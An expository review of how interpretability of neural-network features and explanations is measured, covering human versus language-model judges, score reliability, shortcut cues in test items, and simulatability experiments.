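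The people in Tian and colleagues' experiment came closer to such a test, because they compared new texts with examples of what activates a feature. They were judging similarity, but anyone predicting activations from the same examples would probably have relied on the same judgement and expected the feature to activate on most of the texts it missed. The result shows that a person can recognise the pattern in a feature's examples and still be unable to tell which texts the feature will miss. It doesn't show how often people would be wrong on ordinary texts, because the researchers had picked these texts because the feature missed them.

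## Language models in place of human subjects

Testing people is slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues put the cost of the 2023 comparison of nine image models at $12,000 or more for 767 units. At that price per unit, testing a sparse autoencoder with a million features would cost about $16 million. Researchers therefore often give the test to a program, usually a language model, and treat its score as if it were a person's.

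A language model can replace human subjects only if its scores correlate with people's scores and stay about the same when researchers repeat the test. If the test includes an explanation, the scores must also depend on what the explanation says, not on an accident in how researchers built the items.

### Agreement on the intruder test

People and models do the same task in the intruder test, so their scores can be compared directly. Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, 50 items for each of the 56 latents they had judged themselves. The rank correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.85. The ordinary correlation with the human scores was 0.84 for Claude, 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32b and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70b. It was 0.64 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8b, which found the intruder 27% of the time.

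Whether 0.85 is high depends on how well two people agree. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the correlation between two people was 0.87. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. Each person saw only three to five items per latent, so these scores are crude. With 40 latents, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.77 to 0.93 for the two people and from about 0.48 to 0.82 for Claude and the second person, so Claude may be as good as another person or clearly worse.

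A correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If a judge scored 20 points lower than people on every latent, the correlation would still be 1. People usually scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude was not finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. But these people had designed the test, and laypeople might have scored lower.

### Newer models and looser tasks

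Researchers have since compared newer models with people, but on other tasks. In *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens to its specialised parts, two people and a language model independently labelled the same examples. The model agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small and could have missed a sizeable one.

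For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility of an automated system's interpretations of 40 features. When a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass, the system's own scores matched the first researcher's pass-or-fail judgments on 38 features and the second's on 37. The sample included features with low, middle and high scores, so a judge that passed everything would probably not have done as well. But an interpretation can be plausible and wrong, and the researchers did not have to predict any activations.

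In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), the language model Qwen3-235B and three psychologists decided which of 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists first judged separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion. From the published totals we can work out all four combinations:

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 |
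| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The model accepted 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists had rejected 64% of the features it accepted. The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70%, which is lower than the 81% agreement that a judge would have reached by rejecting every candidate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

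κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The model accepted 40% of the candidates and the psychologists 19%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both accept about 8% and both reject about 49%, so they would agree on 56%. Kappa is then about 0.31, far below 1, which would be perfect agreement.

Here the model judged features more leniently than people did, whereas in the intruder test it scored lower than they did. These results are compatible because an intruder item has a right answer, so a lenient judge can't raise a latent's score. A judgment of whether a feature is valid, however, depends on how strict the judge is.

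In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated images that three methods had generated for 100 features. The people and both models gave the same method the highest average score, but this is only weak evidence that they agreed on any particular feature.

Two language models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between Claude Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-4o's ratings of feature coherence, but has no human ratings to compare them with. Among Paulo and Belrose's judges, the four larger models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another, but at 0.77 to 0.84 with human scores. Some of this gap arises because the human scores are based on fewer items and are noisier. The rest may come from tendencies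 that language models share, which comparing one model with another can't reveal.

### A similarity model as the judge of images

For image models, the judge doesn't need language. Zimmermann and colleagues automated the forced choice with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look. Its developers fine-tuned it to match people's judgements of similarity. Their program compares each query image with the strongly activating and the weakly activating references and calculates

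Δ = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

It does this for the query image that activates the unit strongly (Δ₊) and for the one that doesn't (Δ₋). The probability of a correct choice is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ₊ − Δ₋)/c))

and the average of p over 20 items is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. The constant c sets how confident the program is. Zimmermann and colleagues report a value of 0.16, which they fitted to human scores for 5% of the tested units. Their published formula multiplies by the constant, but with similarities between −1 and 1 no score could then exceed 0.66, and many of theirs are above 0.9, so dividing seems to be what they meant.

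Suppose a unit responds to feathers. The strongly activating query image shows an owl, with an average similarity of 0.55 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ = 0.25. The other query image shows a car, with average similarities of 0.30 and 0.35, so Δ₋ = −0.05. The difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋ is 0.30, and p is about 0.87.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the program's scores with the human scores from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 for scores averaged over each model and 0.80 for single units. Each human score is the share of about 30 people who chose correctly, so it is noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that this noise limited the single-unit correlation to about 0.82 at most.

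They also used the program to make predictions. They picked the untested units with the highest and lowest scores in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, 42 of each, and then ran the experiment with 236 people. People did best on the units with high scores, worst on those with low scores and in between on random units. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, partly because extreme units give a higher correlation than a random sample would.

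The choice of similarity model matters. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an older model, LPIPS, which agreed with people only for the early layers of ResNet-50. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) extends the approach to an odd-one-out task, in which a similarity model checks whether the inputs that most activate a unit look alike. A second version measures how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. The conference abstract reports no comparison with people for either version.

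These validations use easy items, whose query images come from the two ends of the ranking. A program that compares whole pictures can succeed on them for the same reason as a person who thinks the feather unit responds to birds. It would probably fail the experiment with covered photographs, because the two query images there are almost identical. The score is therefore a good substitute for the human forced choice and, like that test, cannot show which part of an image matters.

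### Whether a second run gives the same score

A researcher who scores a feature has to choose texts, draw test examples from them and pick a model to write the explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter by changing one thing at a time. They scored up to about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth measure, purity, which reflects whether a feature's strongest activations fall on texts that fit the explanation.

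Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature is how much its score changes from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 between repeated scores of the same feature. Then the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the standard deviation between features is only 0.05, the same run-to-run noise gives an ICC of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. A low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy or that the features are much alike. In either case, a single run can't reliably rank the features.

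By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
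| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely depend on how someone phrases the explanation if the test examples stay the same. But a feature's simulation score on one draw of examples is almost useless for predicting its score on another draw from the same collection. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance.

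Scores can reasonably depend somewhat on the collection of texts, because a feature for computer code may look clear on GitHub and mean little on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing. Fuzzing had poor reliability under all four changes, including the change in wording.

Averaging over several draws would help if the ICC is above zero. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of an average over k draws is

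k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Detection would need about 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75. Simulation has an ICC of about zero, so no practical number of draws would be enough. Human judges would have the same problem, because a new draw also changes the texts they see. The remedy for both human and model judges is to use more items per feature.

Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that such choices affect scores more than the architecture of the sparse autoencoder does. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. But they compared only three architectures, and more varied designs might account for more of the variance. Comparisons of architectures also average scores over many features, and an average is much less noisy than a single score. If a feature's score varies by 0.2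 from draw to draw, an average over 250 features varies by only 0.2/√250, or about 0.013.

Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four text collections, so two papers that use different texts may report different scores for equally good autoencoders.

One model, Gemini Flash, did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show whether another judge would score differently. A single judge's settings can also change the results a great deal. Jedryszek and Crook tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on intruder items about protein features that each responded to one amino acid, so the items were certain to have a clear answer. The model was right 17% of the time when its reply was limited to 16 tokens and 97% of the time when the limit was 512. Without these control items, they might have concluded that the features made no sense.

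### Scoring without reading the explanation

A judge can agree with people and give stable scores without using the explanation, if something else in the items reveals the answer. Chen examined fuzzing items from Neuronpedia, a public website about sparse autoencoder features. The sample covers 500 features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and 1,001 runs. In each run, a language model judged about 20 activating and five non-activating texts.

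Neuronpedia had cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91% of them the peak was on the ninth token, the centre. A rule that accepts a text whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the explanation or the words, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (the average of the share of activating texts it accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects). The language models, which were given the explanations, scored 0.838.

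The rule's accuracy of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia did not store which tokens it had marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code, without knowing for certain which version had produced them. In the rebuilt items, the marks in non-activating texts almost never fall on the centre. If the marks were placed at random, with an average of 3.6 on 17 tokens, about 21% of these texts would have one on the centre, and the rule would misclassify them. Its accuracy would then drop to 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant in a run-by-run comparison.

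A second rule avoids the problem by only counting the marks. Activating texts had 1.9 marks on average, fewer than non-activating ones, and this rule scored 0.969. The paper is a preprint by a single author, Chen, and its results for GPT-2 small come from one autoencoder. But two of the three other public sources of test items in the study also had giveaways. OpenAI's neuron data listed the most strongly activating texts first, so a rule that predicts activity on the first five texts correlated at 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

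This doesn't prove that the language models used these cues. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the texts. The centre mark pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 items for each of three judges, and they answered most of those correctly. But the judges tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, so they may have made some use of the count.

Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features score highest. For 49 features, one scorer's simulation scores on texts with and without the cue had a rank correlation of 0.73. Scores were generally higher with the cue, but the test did not show that the cue had reordered the features. A fuzzing score of 0.838 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good, though the ranking of explanations may still be sound.

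A researcher can check whether a judge relies on the explanation by keeping the items the same and swapping in another feature's explanation. If the score hardly changes, the judge was relying on something else. Chen did this with texts cut at random positions, so that the peak could be anywhere. A commercial scorer called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.194 and 0.019, so both judges evidently used the content of the explanations.

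This control is harder to pass when the substitute explanation is closer to the right one. If the feature responds to "Paris" and the substitute is about tennis, a judge with a rough idea of the topic will pass. Replacing "Paris" with "cities" would show whether the judge uses the detail. The check also doesn't show whether a person would read the explanation the same way. Zhang and Wang likewise ask that an explanation predict a feature's behaviour better than an uninformative baseline.

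### Features of untrained networks

A feature may have nothing to do with what the model has learned, even if a judge relies on an accurate explanation of it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents per autoencoder and judged them by fuzzing.

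The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions of the smaller models scored lower than the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token in the trained model a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why the random networks scored well. Even a random network starts with the same list of numbers for "stop" wherever the word appears, and its layers preserve much of that regularity. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for "stop", which the explanation "the word 'stop'" correctly describes. If the numbers change every time, no latent can detect the word.

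To see whether the latents differed in other ways, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share p of the total activation falls on a given token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 if the latent responds only to "stop", and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. It stayed lower in the random networks, where latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

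Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't distinguish trained networks from random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. The judge did not make a mistake, since people would probably find a latent for "stop" easy to understand too. A high score, from a person or a machine, can show that a unit is coherent and its explanation accurate, but not that training produced the concept. A trained network's score therefore needs to be compared with a random network's.

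### When the judge knows more than people do

Suppose a latent is active on texts about broken promises in Finnish, Thai and Amharic. A language model that reads all three languages could easily find the intruder, while someone who reads only English would have to guess. The model's high score would correctly measure how coherent the latent is, but not whether that person can understand it.

A high overall correlation doesn't rule this out. Suppose the model and people get identical scores on 95 of 100 latents, with an average of 65% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. On the other five, the model scores 90% and people score 20%. The correlation would still be about 0.87, but those five could be the concepts a researcher hoped to learn from the model. Finding them requires comparing the two scores latent by latent, with enough human answers for each.

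Paulo and Belrose found that people scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is reassuring about that model and those latents. The result can't be extended to later judges, which have more knowledge and better reasoning ability. Some of the 183 features that Qwen accepted and the psychologists rejected may be real patterns that only the model detected, and others may be mistakes, but the totals don't distinguish between the two.

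*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that its computed measures of concept clarity and similarity often did better than the human participants, and treats this as a sign that the measures are reliable. That conclusion is fair if the measures predict the typical human answer better than one tired participant does. But if they succeed on items where most people fail, they no longer measure what people can understand.

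Protein models are a good test for this problem because few people know enough biochemistry to recognise what a latent responds to. Jedryszek and Crook used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead of people. It saw the stretches of protein, the proteins' names and up to five nearby entries from a biological database, far more than a layperson could use. Yet it did no better than the rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids, and 16 of the 17 latents that it passed also passed under that rule. The judge seems to have made little use of its wider knowledge, and a layperson who knew no biology could probably have matched it by comparing the highlighted letters.

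In a separate step, the same model wrote a description of each of the 17 latents, and Jedryszek and Crook checked the descriptions against the database. The model named the right amino acid every time, and its claim about the biological context held up for 11 of the 16 latents where they could test it. One latent responds to the amino acid histidine when arginine and aspartate follow it, a sequence with a known function in certain enzymes. Anyone can learn to spot this sequence, which is written HRD in the one-letter code for amino acids. Other latents respond to places where a protein binds zinc. One of these scored only 42% in the intruder test, below the pass mark of 50%, although the database supported its description. It would take a test with biochemists to show whether they could find such places in a new protein, with or without the description.

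## Predicting a model's output with the help of its concepts

A biochemist who can find zinc-binding sites in a new protein knows when the latent for those sites is active, but not what the model then does. People who rely on a model often need to know what it will output. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs on new inputs.

Suppose a company uses a model to sort complaints into urgent and routine, and the model relies partly on the broken-promise feature. In forward simulation, a person reads a new complaint and predicts how the model will sort it. In counterfactual simulation, she first sees a complaint and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the complaint. For example, she might see that the model marked "You guaranteed delivery before Christmas, and the box came in January" as urgent, then predict its output for "The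 box came in January." If she knows how much the broken promise matters, she should expect the model to mark the altered version as routine.

### Why the score needs a comparison

People can often predict a good model's output by doing its task themselves. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well people could predict a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative and was right 81% of the time. Someone who judged every review correctly would predict its output correctly 81% of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the test reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which reduces that person's score to 50%.

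Their subjects still averaged 63% on the reviews before seeing any explanations, and 71% on a second task. A score of 70% with explanations could therefore mean that the explanations helped, had no effect or did harm. The useful measure is the gain, which is accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them.

Hase and Bansal calculated the gain by testing the same people twice on the same items, always with explanations the second time. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people may improve through practice alone. They used separate groups, so each person saw either explanations or none.

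In forward simulation, the subject must not see the explanation of a test item, because it can reveal the model's output. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, lists the words that pushed the classifier towards its output and adds up their weights, and the total reveals the output. In counterfactual simulation, the subject can see the explanation during the test, because it explains the original input and the question is about the altered one. The subject can also see a description of the whole model, since they still have to apply it to the new case.

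### Film reviews, incomes and apartment prices

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Besides the model for reviews, they used one that predicts from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as the presence of one word. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The fourth combines LIME with these three.

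In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. They could not look back at the examples, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later design that alternates learning and testing to reduce this problem.

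LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11 ± 9 percentage points (the margin is a 95% confidence interval). In the other nine combinations of method and task, accuracy changed by between −2 and +5 points, and none of the changes was significant. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes improved counterfactual simulation by 10 ± 9 points. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance if no explanation helped. But the experiment was too small to show that explanations don't help, because the margins are so wide that each of the other nine combinations could also have a true gain of 10 points.

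An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output, as happened with one film review. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. In the altered version, the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". The rule no longer applied without "bittersweet", so it couldn't help the students tell that the output had become negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were right.

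The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its decision. Higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. An increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between about −3 and +5 percentage points.

A larger set of experiments varied the model's presentation but kept its predictions the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed 3,800 people a model that estimates apartment prices from either two or eight features of the apartment, such as the number of bathrooms. Some people saw the formula, with the dollar value of each feature, and others saw only the model's estimates.

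In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found both results again in a second experiment, although they had not planned the comparison for the eight-feature formula.

People who could predict the model better were not better at noticing its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw a formula corrected this estimate less than people who did not. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment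 itself.

### Heatmaps

Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps that explain an image classifier's output by highlighting the parts of the picture that influenced it. They recruited 1,150 people and used the answers of 723. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Heatmaps appeared only during study, but people could look back at the study pictures during the test, so that memory mattered less.

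The first classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which laypeople can't do. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the average accuracy over the three rounds for people without heatmaps and for the best of six heatmap methods. The last column uses the earlier formula that corrects for guessing, but replaces the chance level with the accuracy without heatmaps.

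| Task | No heatmaps | Best method | Share of the remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 54% |
| Leaves | 75% | 85% | 40% |
| Foxes | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the best of six methods will rank first partly by luck. Still, three methods helped significantly with the dogs and three with the leaves, though only SmoothGrad helped with both. A control group saw heatmaps that marked whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. This group did about as well as people without heatmaps, so the gains did not come simply from having something extra to look at.

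None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. A viewer understands at once when the snow in a wolf picture is highlighted, but when the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, she doesn't know whether their width, shape or colour matters. In their data, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

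A named concept, such as "broad ears", could supply information that the heatmap leaves out. This is a good reason to try concepts as explanations, although the experiment did not test concept explanations.

### How many concepts one explanation can hold

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested explanations made of concepts. They did not extract the concepts from the network. They took pictures in which people had already labelled objects and fitted a weighted sum of these labels to the outputs of a model that recognises scenes. For "bedroom", the sum begins

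4.2 × bed − 1.5 × coffee table + 1.3 × sky − 1.3 × sofa − …

where each object counts as 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. The whole sum has 37 objects. Some methods draw on many more concepts, up to 1,197 in one case.

The researchers divided 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk into four groups. Three groups saw a picture with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. As they ticked, the program updated the scores of four possible scenes. The fourth group saw ten example pictures of each scene instead of concepts.

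| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Correct predictions of the model's output | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

People overlooked more of the concepts when the list was longer, but the predictions hardly changed. With 32 concepts each one probably matters less, so that a missed sofa does little damage. The lead of the concepts over the example pictures is also uncertain. If the groups were of equal size and the published standard deviations describe differences between people, the standard error of the difference between 64.8% and 60.0% is about

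√((23.9² + 30.2²) / 31) ≈ 6.9 points

which is larger than the difference itself. There was no group without any explanation, so we can't calculate a gain.

The predictions in the three concept groups were not entirely the subjects' own either, because Ramaswamy and colleagues counted whichever scene scored highest on the concepts a person had ticked as that person's prediction. They also used only pictures for which perfect ticking would lead to the model's output. The percentages therefore measure how often people recognise objects well enough for the formula to give the model's output. A person could score well without learning anything about how the model weighs a bed against a sofa.

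Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contain no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on people's preferences and on the finding that people recognized concepts less well as the number of concepts grew. After seeing the accuracy of explanations of different lengths, 82% of people preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. But nobody had to work with more than 32 concepts, and people's predictions were no worse with 32 than with 8. The experiment shows that long lists are tiring and slow to use, but it doesn't establish the length at which they stop being useful.

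### ConSim

ConSim, a 2025 framework by Poché and colleagues, tests concepts extracted from the model itself and uses a language model in place of the human subject. This language model, called the simulator, predicts the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that names a person's profession from a short biography.

The test has three phases. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each profession. In the learning phase, it sees biographies with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each output. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the outputs for new biographies without any explanation of them. Each concept appears as the five words that activate it most, along with the five that activate it least if it can take negative values.

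To compare several ways of extracting concepts, Poché and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to predict which profession a classifier would assign to a biography. When GPT-4o-mini was given the professions' real names, explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the biographies itself without using the concepts, so they replaced the names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". Explanations then clearly helped.

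Over all the settings, non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations only from positive parts, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with another method. PCA and SVD, which compress the activations into as few directions as possible, ranked below giving no explanation. The ranks reflect only how often one method beat another, so a method could come first by winning many comparisons by a small margin. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

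### What the simulator already knew

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, re-examined the framework using four language models as simulators. Each had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. The extraction methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. But on several datasets, a simulator already scored above 0.7 when it had seen only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's outputs and no explanations.

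This is surprisingly high, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test items. Let c be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator predicts, and e the share of its errors. Then

score = 0.5c + 0.5e

A simulator that always gives the right answer has c = 1 and e = 0, and scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator must predict 40% of the errors (e = 0.4) even if c = 1, and half of them if c = 0.9.

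A simulator that knows nothing about the classifier can predict the classifier's mistakes only if it tends to make the same ones. For instance, given the biography of a surgeon who writes mostly about her patients and her teaching, both may answer "physician". The simulator's answer correctly predicts the classifier's output, but it is only the simulator's own classification of the biography.

The explanations then add little. For the professions dentist, physician and surgeon, one method represented "dentist" by words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as a concept that counts against "dentist". Both methods led to an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

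Concepts produced small gains with three of the four simulators, so Poché and colleagues don't claim that simulators ignore explanations altogether. Explanations helped most on texts labelled with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own judgement was less useful. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might make better use of explanations.

Hiding the class names was supposed to force the simulator to use the concepts, but it let an explanation score well just by revealing the names. To show this, Poché and colleagues added a trivial explanation in which the only concept for each class is its name. For example, the concept given for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method in all the tests with hidden names.

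The words "D.D.S." and "teeth" reveal the hidden name almost as well. Some of the gain in the original experiment may therefore have come from the simulator working out which class was which. A method should at least beat the trivial explanation before anyone concludes that its concepts convey how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including the trivial explanation in every test with hidden names. They also recommend using even more of the classifier's errors, since these best show whether the simulator can predict the classifier or only do the task.

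People know what a dentist is too, so a human subject could use both shortcuts.

### Explanations that a model writes itself

Researchers use the same kind of test on a language model's explanations of its own answers, although these self-explanations are not concepts extracted from the network. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and two language models a yes-or-no question with a model's answer, then asked them to predict that model's answer to an altered question. Self-explanations helped both the people and the language models make these predictions.

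Explanations raised the weaker language model's accuracy by about 0.31 and the stronger one's by about 0.15, because the stronger one already did better without them. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing yes or no. It had probably declined to answer many of these questions, so part of its gain may come from answering more often.

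In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer questions about a passage. Explanations the models wrote after answering raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering raised it by 18 to 24. But much of the gain from reasoning seems to come from information about the passage that helps predict any model. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points to accuracy in predicting Llama 3, and three quarters as much, 18 points on average, in predicting the other two models.

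### Predicting a model without sharing its concepts

A person who predicts a model's output well may be using her own concepts rather than the model's. In the scene model that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied, the explanation for "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the model may well recognise bathrooms without first recognising toilets. Someone who looks for a toilet would still predict most of the model's "bathroom" outputs.

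A person whose concept differs from the model's would find this out only from a picture on which the two concepts give different answers, such as one of a toilet in a shop window. The labelled pictures used to produce an explanation may include no such cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a model's "hockey arena" output by a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when they used one collection of pictures, and by a plaything and a road when they used another. Both lists fit the pictures they came from, but a person who learned the second would probably do badly at predicting the model's output on pictures from the first collection.

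It is also possible to understand one concept perfectly and still predict the model badly. Someone who recognises every bed knows the most important part of the explanation for "bedroom". But if the picture also shows a coffee table, a sofa, a drinking glass and a television, these objects contribute

4.2 − 1.5 − 1.3 − 1.0 − 0.9 = −0.5

and together they count slightly against "bedroom". To predict the model's output here, she needs to know about the other objects and their weights, and no test of how well she understands "bed" would reveal that she doesn't.

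## What makes a category hard for people to learn

The preceding tests measure which units people find hard, but they don't predict how hard a concept should be for someone new to it. Psychologists have studied this question using categories they invented, so they know the exact rule for each category and can count a learner's mistakes. If a category's structure determines how hard it is to learn, a calculation based on structure might also predict which of a network's concepts people could learn.

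### Eight objects, six types

In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used sets of eight objects that differ in three properties. For example, each object might be a square or a triangle, black or white, and large or small. The learner sees one object at a time, says whether it belongs to group A or group B, and hears the right answer. She continues until she stops making mistakes.

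There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects for group A, but many have the same structure. For example, "all the squares" and "all the black objects" differ only in which property defines the group. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* notes that the 70 groupings have only six different structures. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Objects in group A | What they have in common |
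|---|---|---|
| I | All four squares | Shape alone decides |
| II | Both black squares, both white triangles | Shape and colour decide together, and size is irrelevant |
| III | Both black squares, large white square, small black triangle | Large objects must be square, small ones must be black |
| IV | Both black squares, large white square, large black triangle | At least two of the properties square, black and large |
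| V | Both black squares, large white square, small white triangle | Squares, except that the small white square and the small white triangle have changed places |
| VI | Large black square, small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle | One or all three of the properties square, black and large |

*Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) reports that people in the 1961 study made the fewest errors on Type I, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest.

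The position of Type II was unexpected because, if people simply assume that similar objects belong together, it should be harder than Type IV. In Type II, every object has two of its three closest neighbours in the other group. In Type IV, one object in each group has all three in its own group, and the remaining objects have at most two in the other group.

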